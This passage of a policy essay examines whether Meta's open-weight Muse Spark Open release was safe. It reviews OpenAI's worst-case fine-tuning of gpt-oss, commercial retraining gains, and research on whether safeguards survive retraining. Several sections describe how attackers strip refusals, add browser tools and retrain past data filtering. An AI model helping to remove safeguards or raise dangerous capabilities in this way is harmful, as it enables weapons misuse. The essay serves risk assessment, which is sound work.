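It is unclear which rules Meta applied. The announcement refers to a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", while the Glimmer card in August still used the April name. Meta does not say in the announcement whether the content changed along with the name, as it did in April. If it did, the clauses on domain training and retraining by adversaries may have changed too.

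The missing results matter more because of Meta's earlier ratings. In its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, Meta judged the first Muse Spark likely to reach the high threshold for chemical and biological risk before safeguards. Muse Spark Open is version 1.2 of that model.

| Model | Access | Chemical and biological rating before safeguards | Basis for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.0 | Closed | Likely high | Layered safeguards |
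| Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed, with an API | High | Moderate or lower after safeguards |
| Muse Glimmer | Open weights | Moderate or lower | Too weak to count as Frontier AI |
| Muse Spark Open (1.2) | Open weights | Absent from the announcement | Met the thresholds for release |
| Muse Wonder | Closed | High not ruled out | Moderate or lower after safeguards |

For version 1.1, Meta reduced the risk with refusals and with systems that track users' activity over time and deter persistent misuse. It applied these safeguards to the API, and people who run the weights themselves can avoid the tracking. Unless version 1.2 is less capable in biology than version 1.1, Meta needed another reason to rate the open version safe enough, and each possible reason would need different evidence. Meta may have found that the open version's extra safety training withstands further training, or removed dangerous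 knowledge from the weights. It may also have judged the added risk small compared with the risk from models such as Kimi K3.

The rating before safeguards does not explain why Muse Wonder stayed closed either. Pogorelec (2026), in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*, reports that Meta could not rule out a high chemical and biological rating for the model without safeguards, and rated the remaining risk moderate or lower with them. That is close to Meta's finding for Muse Spark 1.1, whose successor it opened. According to Kitson, Wang's explanation was that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. Meta can change this policy whenever it likes, and the policy depends on how a model ranks among Meta's own. When a stronger model replaces Muse Wonder, that reason for keeping Wonder's weights private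 will no longer apply, even if Wonder is no safer.

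## Evidence on how far modification raises capability, and whether it can be foreseen

Meta's reply to its critics depends on whether a developer can train its own model to be dangerous and use the result to predict how far outsiders will raise the model's dangerous capabilities. OpenAI tried this in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model. Since then, several companies have retrained open-weight models for law and office work and published the gains, and researchers have looked for safeguards that survive retraining.

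### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI modified gpt-oss as an attacker might. OpenAI made a copy that hardly ever refused a harmful request, then trained copies for biology and for cybersecurity and gave them tools such as a web browser. It wanted to see whether any copy would reach its own "High" risk threshold. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

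OpenAI had already judged o3, a closed model, to be below High in both fields, so it used o3 for comparison. It also ran the biology tests on three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Retrained gpt-oss compared with | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss as released | Substantially better on many tests | Slightly better on professional-level challenges, within the margin of error |
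| o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's tests, worse on the others | No better on any test |
| Other open-weight models | Ahead in general, often by little | No comparison |
| Human experts | Ahead on some written questions, behind at finding errors in laboratory protocols | No human baseline; 0% on simulated networks without hints |

The biology gains came mostly from ability the model already had. On one set of long written questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained copy beat the experts' score of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to the browser.

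Neither change helped much in cybersecurity. The original model never refused those tasks, and the retrained one did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts. It failed mainly through general faults such as managing its time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon. OpenAI also tried other kinds of training and scaffolding, and none added more than four percentage points.

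OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field, even after training with OpenAI's best methods. OpenAI then released the weights.

Three outside reviewers, METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, gave feedback on the study, and SecureBio worked with OpenAI on four further biology tests. Those tests were a little less reassuring than OpenAI's own. The retrained model averaged about the same as o3, and 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Matching o3 still left it below High, but perhaps not far below, because OpenAI had begun treating its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology only weeks earlier.

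Wallace and colleagues' conclusion applies to an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. That covers most criminals and many companies. A government could spend more, and any attacker might benefit from methods developed after August 2025.

Wallace and colleagues concede that they may not have reached the model's maximum capability. Their training data was small and left out some skills, their scaffolds were basic, and further training on large amounts of text might have added knowledge that their method could not. They also estimate that the model would need about 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level cybersecurity challenges. They think so many attempts would deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live network,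 but a well-funded attacker could make them when searching public code for flaws.

The study's scores probably overstate the risk added by releasing gpt-oss, because OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible but did not retrain the rival open models. Wallace and colleagues still warn that a series of small steps could bring open models to a high level of risk.

For gpt-oss itself, the study supports Meta's position. A developer with far more skill than most attackers trained the model for harm and found that it stayed below a stated threshold. This is much better evidence than a test of the released version, which would have scored zero on questions the model could answer. The study gives less support to Meta's hope of an "upper bound", because a better scaffold might correct many of the faults that limited the model in cybersecurity.

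Meta also cannot apply the result to its own models. In August 2025 OpenAI judged every model it had evaluated to be meaningfully below High in cybersecurity. By July 2026 Meta could not rule out a high cyber rating for Muse Spark 1.1 before safeguards. An error of four points matters little far from a threshold, but it could change the rating of a model near one. Meta did not measure cyber risk separately for its small open model, Muse Glimmer. According to the card that Unsloth reproduces, Meta inferred a rating of moderate or lower because Glimmer was broadly weaker than the first Muse Spark. That inference is reasonable for a much weaker model, but it compares the two models as Meta built them and does not address how capable Glimmer could become if someone trained it further.

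### How much outsiders have added

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, published by Tom Davidson and colleagues in December 2023, was an early attempt to measure gains of this kind. It converted each improvement into an equivalent increase in training compute, called the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations scores as well with a web browser as a model trained with 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> does without one, the browser's compute-equivalent gain is 5.

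Most of the enhancements surveyed had a gain above 5 on the relevant benchmarks, and some had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. If outsiders could still get such gains so cheaply, a developer would need a very large margin between a model's measured ability and the threshold.

The figures are now old, however, and Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. Developers have since taken over much of the work that outsiders used to do after release, so the gains now often come before release, when the developer's tests can detect them. OpenAI, for example, had trained gpt-oss extensively to reason and use tools before anyone attacked it, and Wallace and colleagues give this as the reason the attack produced only a small gain in cybersecurity.

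More recent evidence comes from companies that retrain open models for professional work. Applied Compute's *Training a State-of-the-Art Legal Agent with Harvey* (2026) describes a model for lawyers. Results from Fireworks, which sells training and hosting, and from Harvey, a legal AI company, also cover a model for lawyers. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) describes a model for finance, law, consulting and operations.

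| Original model | Retrained by | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | Applied Compute | Share of criteria met | 85.3% to 91.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Fireworks | Mean score | 86.3% to 88.6% |
| Kimi K3 | Harvey | Share of new tasks completed | Up 9 points, nearly double |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Paper Instruments | Average over six benchmarks | Up 4.1 points |

All four companies have a commercial interest in these results, and a company whose retraining failed would be less likely to publish, so the figures probably show what retraining achieves when it goes well. The companies also trained their models for harmless work, for which documents and expert graders are plentiful. A criminal training a model for weapons work would find both harder to get.

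The gains range from a couple of points to a near doubling, partly because the companies count different things. In Harvey's legal benchmark, the model receives an instruction like one from a law-firm partner, reads a closed set of documents and produces a piece of legal work. Experts wrote criteria for each task. A grader can report the share of criteria the model meets, or count only the tasks on which it meets every one.

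A modest gain in the share of criteria a model meets can produce a large gain in the share of tasks it completes. Suppose a task has 20 criteria and the model's chance of meeting each is independent of the others. At Applied Compute's starting rate of 85.3% per criterion, the model would complete about 4% of such tasks. At 91.3%, it would complete about 16%. Real failures tend to cluster, so the difference would usually be smaller, but a gain of six percentage points per criterion could still multiply the number of tasks completed.

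This matters for risk thresholds because an attack also needs every essential step to work. If Meta scores the steps separately, a gain that looks small on each could make the whole attack considerably more likely to succeed. Tests of complete attacks would detect this, though scores may stay at zero until a model is close to succeeding. Every model scored 0% on OpenAI's simulated networks without hints, so those tests could not show whether retraining had brought gpt-oss any closer to success.

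Harvey fine-tuned Kimi K3 but also improved the scaffold used for training and for doing the work, so the 9-point gain cannot all be credited to the new weights. On Harvey's legal tasks, a purpose-built scaffold can add more than twenty points to the share of criteria a model meets without any change to its weights. OpenAI's additional scaffolding helped gpt-oss far less in cybersecurity, which suggests that the gain depends heavily on the task and on how well the original setup suited it.

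In November 2026 Harvey applied its retraining recipe to Muse Spark Open. Graders showed no significant preference for the retrained model's work. The unmodified model was already strong. At the end of October, Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), an outside company's run of the legal benchmark, ranked it second with 25.00% of tasks passed, behind Gemini 4 Argon (27.08%) and ahead of Meta's closed Muse Wonder (23.75%). Vals AI's setup differs from Harvey's, so its figure is only a rough guide to the model's performance before Harvey retrained it.

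The graders' verdict gives Meta's side some support, because it suggests that retraining for a benchmark may add little that people value in practice. The same could be true in biology, where a higher exam score might not help anyone in a laboratory. But the comparison may not hold, because lawyers assess drafting and judgement as well as accuracy, while an attacker may only need a method that works.

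Other companies report larger effects. Thomson Reuters argues in a technical report that a wide range of institutions can reach frontier performance by training open-weight models further. It says its improvements are comparable to those usually seen over several successive generations of models. Its approach is closer to resuming the original developer's training than to light fine-tuning. If this approach also works in dangerous fields, a test with a modest amount of domain training could miss much of the later gain.

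An outsider can also give an open model a more capable model as a tool. Fireworks tested open models that did the legal work themselves but could consult a stronger model. Niko Grupen, Harvey's head of applied research, said that this, together with retraining, closed much of the gap to the best models. A developer that tests its model only by training the weights for a dangerous domain would not measure this kind of help. However, the company that hosts the stronger model can still refuse the requests or ban the account.

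Critics are therefore right that outsiders can improve current open models, often by enough to matter near a threshold. Most gains from fine-tuning alone are of a size that a well-funded developer could have found first. It is harder to judge whether developers actually foresee them, because that would require comparing a forecast published before release with an outsider's result. Meta's promised account of its elicitation would supply part of the forecast.

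Meta may get such outside results quickly. The tools it released with Muse Spark Open support reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving scores, as well as simpler fine-tuning. Meta's engineers wrote on the PyTorch blog that they were "excited to see how far the PyTorch community can take it". Access to good training infrastructure, one of the things that made OpenAI's imagined attacker unusual, is becoming common.

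### Whether safeguards can survive retraining

A determined attempt to remove a model's refusals will succeed. OpenAI cut gpt-oss's refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero while preserving its general ability. The think tank CFG reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, already hosts thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models whose safeguards were deliberately removed. This evidence supports the critics wherever Meta has lowered a model's rating because of its refusals.

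A more durable approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that an attacker who removes the refusals still can't get that knowledge from it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this by filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filter, so that the models differed mainly in their training data.

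The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after the main training. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities. This is the best evidence for Meta's side on safeguards, because it shows that a developer can build some protection into the file that people download.

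It is less clear how well the method would withstand the attacker OpenAI had in mind. Training a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, at six operations per parameter per token. If a processor costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, a million dollars buys about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, more than 50,000 times as many. This comparison exaggerates the attacker's advantage, because computing power is of little use without suitable training text. But it does show that a safeguard can pass a demanding academic test and still face much larger attacks.

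Removing only part of the biology-related training data may do little to reduce a model's biology capability. OpenAI had cut several biology-related sources in gpt-oss's training data by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model that OpenAI had trained without that cut, and found that the two performed about equally on biology tests, as they did on general ones. The comparison was not a controlled experiment because the models were different, but a model can probably learn a fact from half as many documents. Wallace and colleagues add that an attacker might not gain much by restoring the missing material.

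O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or retrieved by a search tool, and more filtering would not change this. In OpenAI's test, the browser was one of the main sources of improvement in biology, so filtering leaves open a route that has already worked. Filtering still helps when the information is hard to find, because the attacker then has to find it without the model's help.

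Cybersecurity is a harder case because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding it to attack, and both depend on programming ability. Meta built Muse Spark Open for coding, so it could not filter out that ability without ruining the product. A developer of open weights therefore has to rely mostly on the model's cyber ability staying below the threshold, or on defenders getting access first.

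The extra safety training that Meta gave Muse Spark Open is the less durable kind of protection. Meta's engineers say on the PyTorch blog that the model has the same base as Muse Spark 1.3, a later version in the series, so Meta does not seem to have trained a separate base model without dangerous knowledge for open release. Meta may have filtered the training data for the whole series, but if it did not, the open version's main protection against misuse in biology is its refusals.
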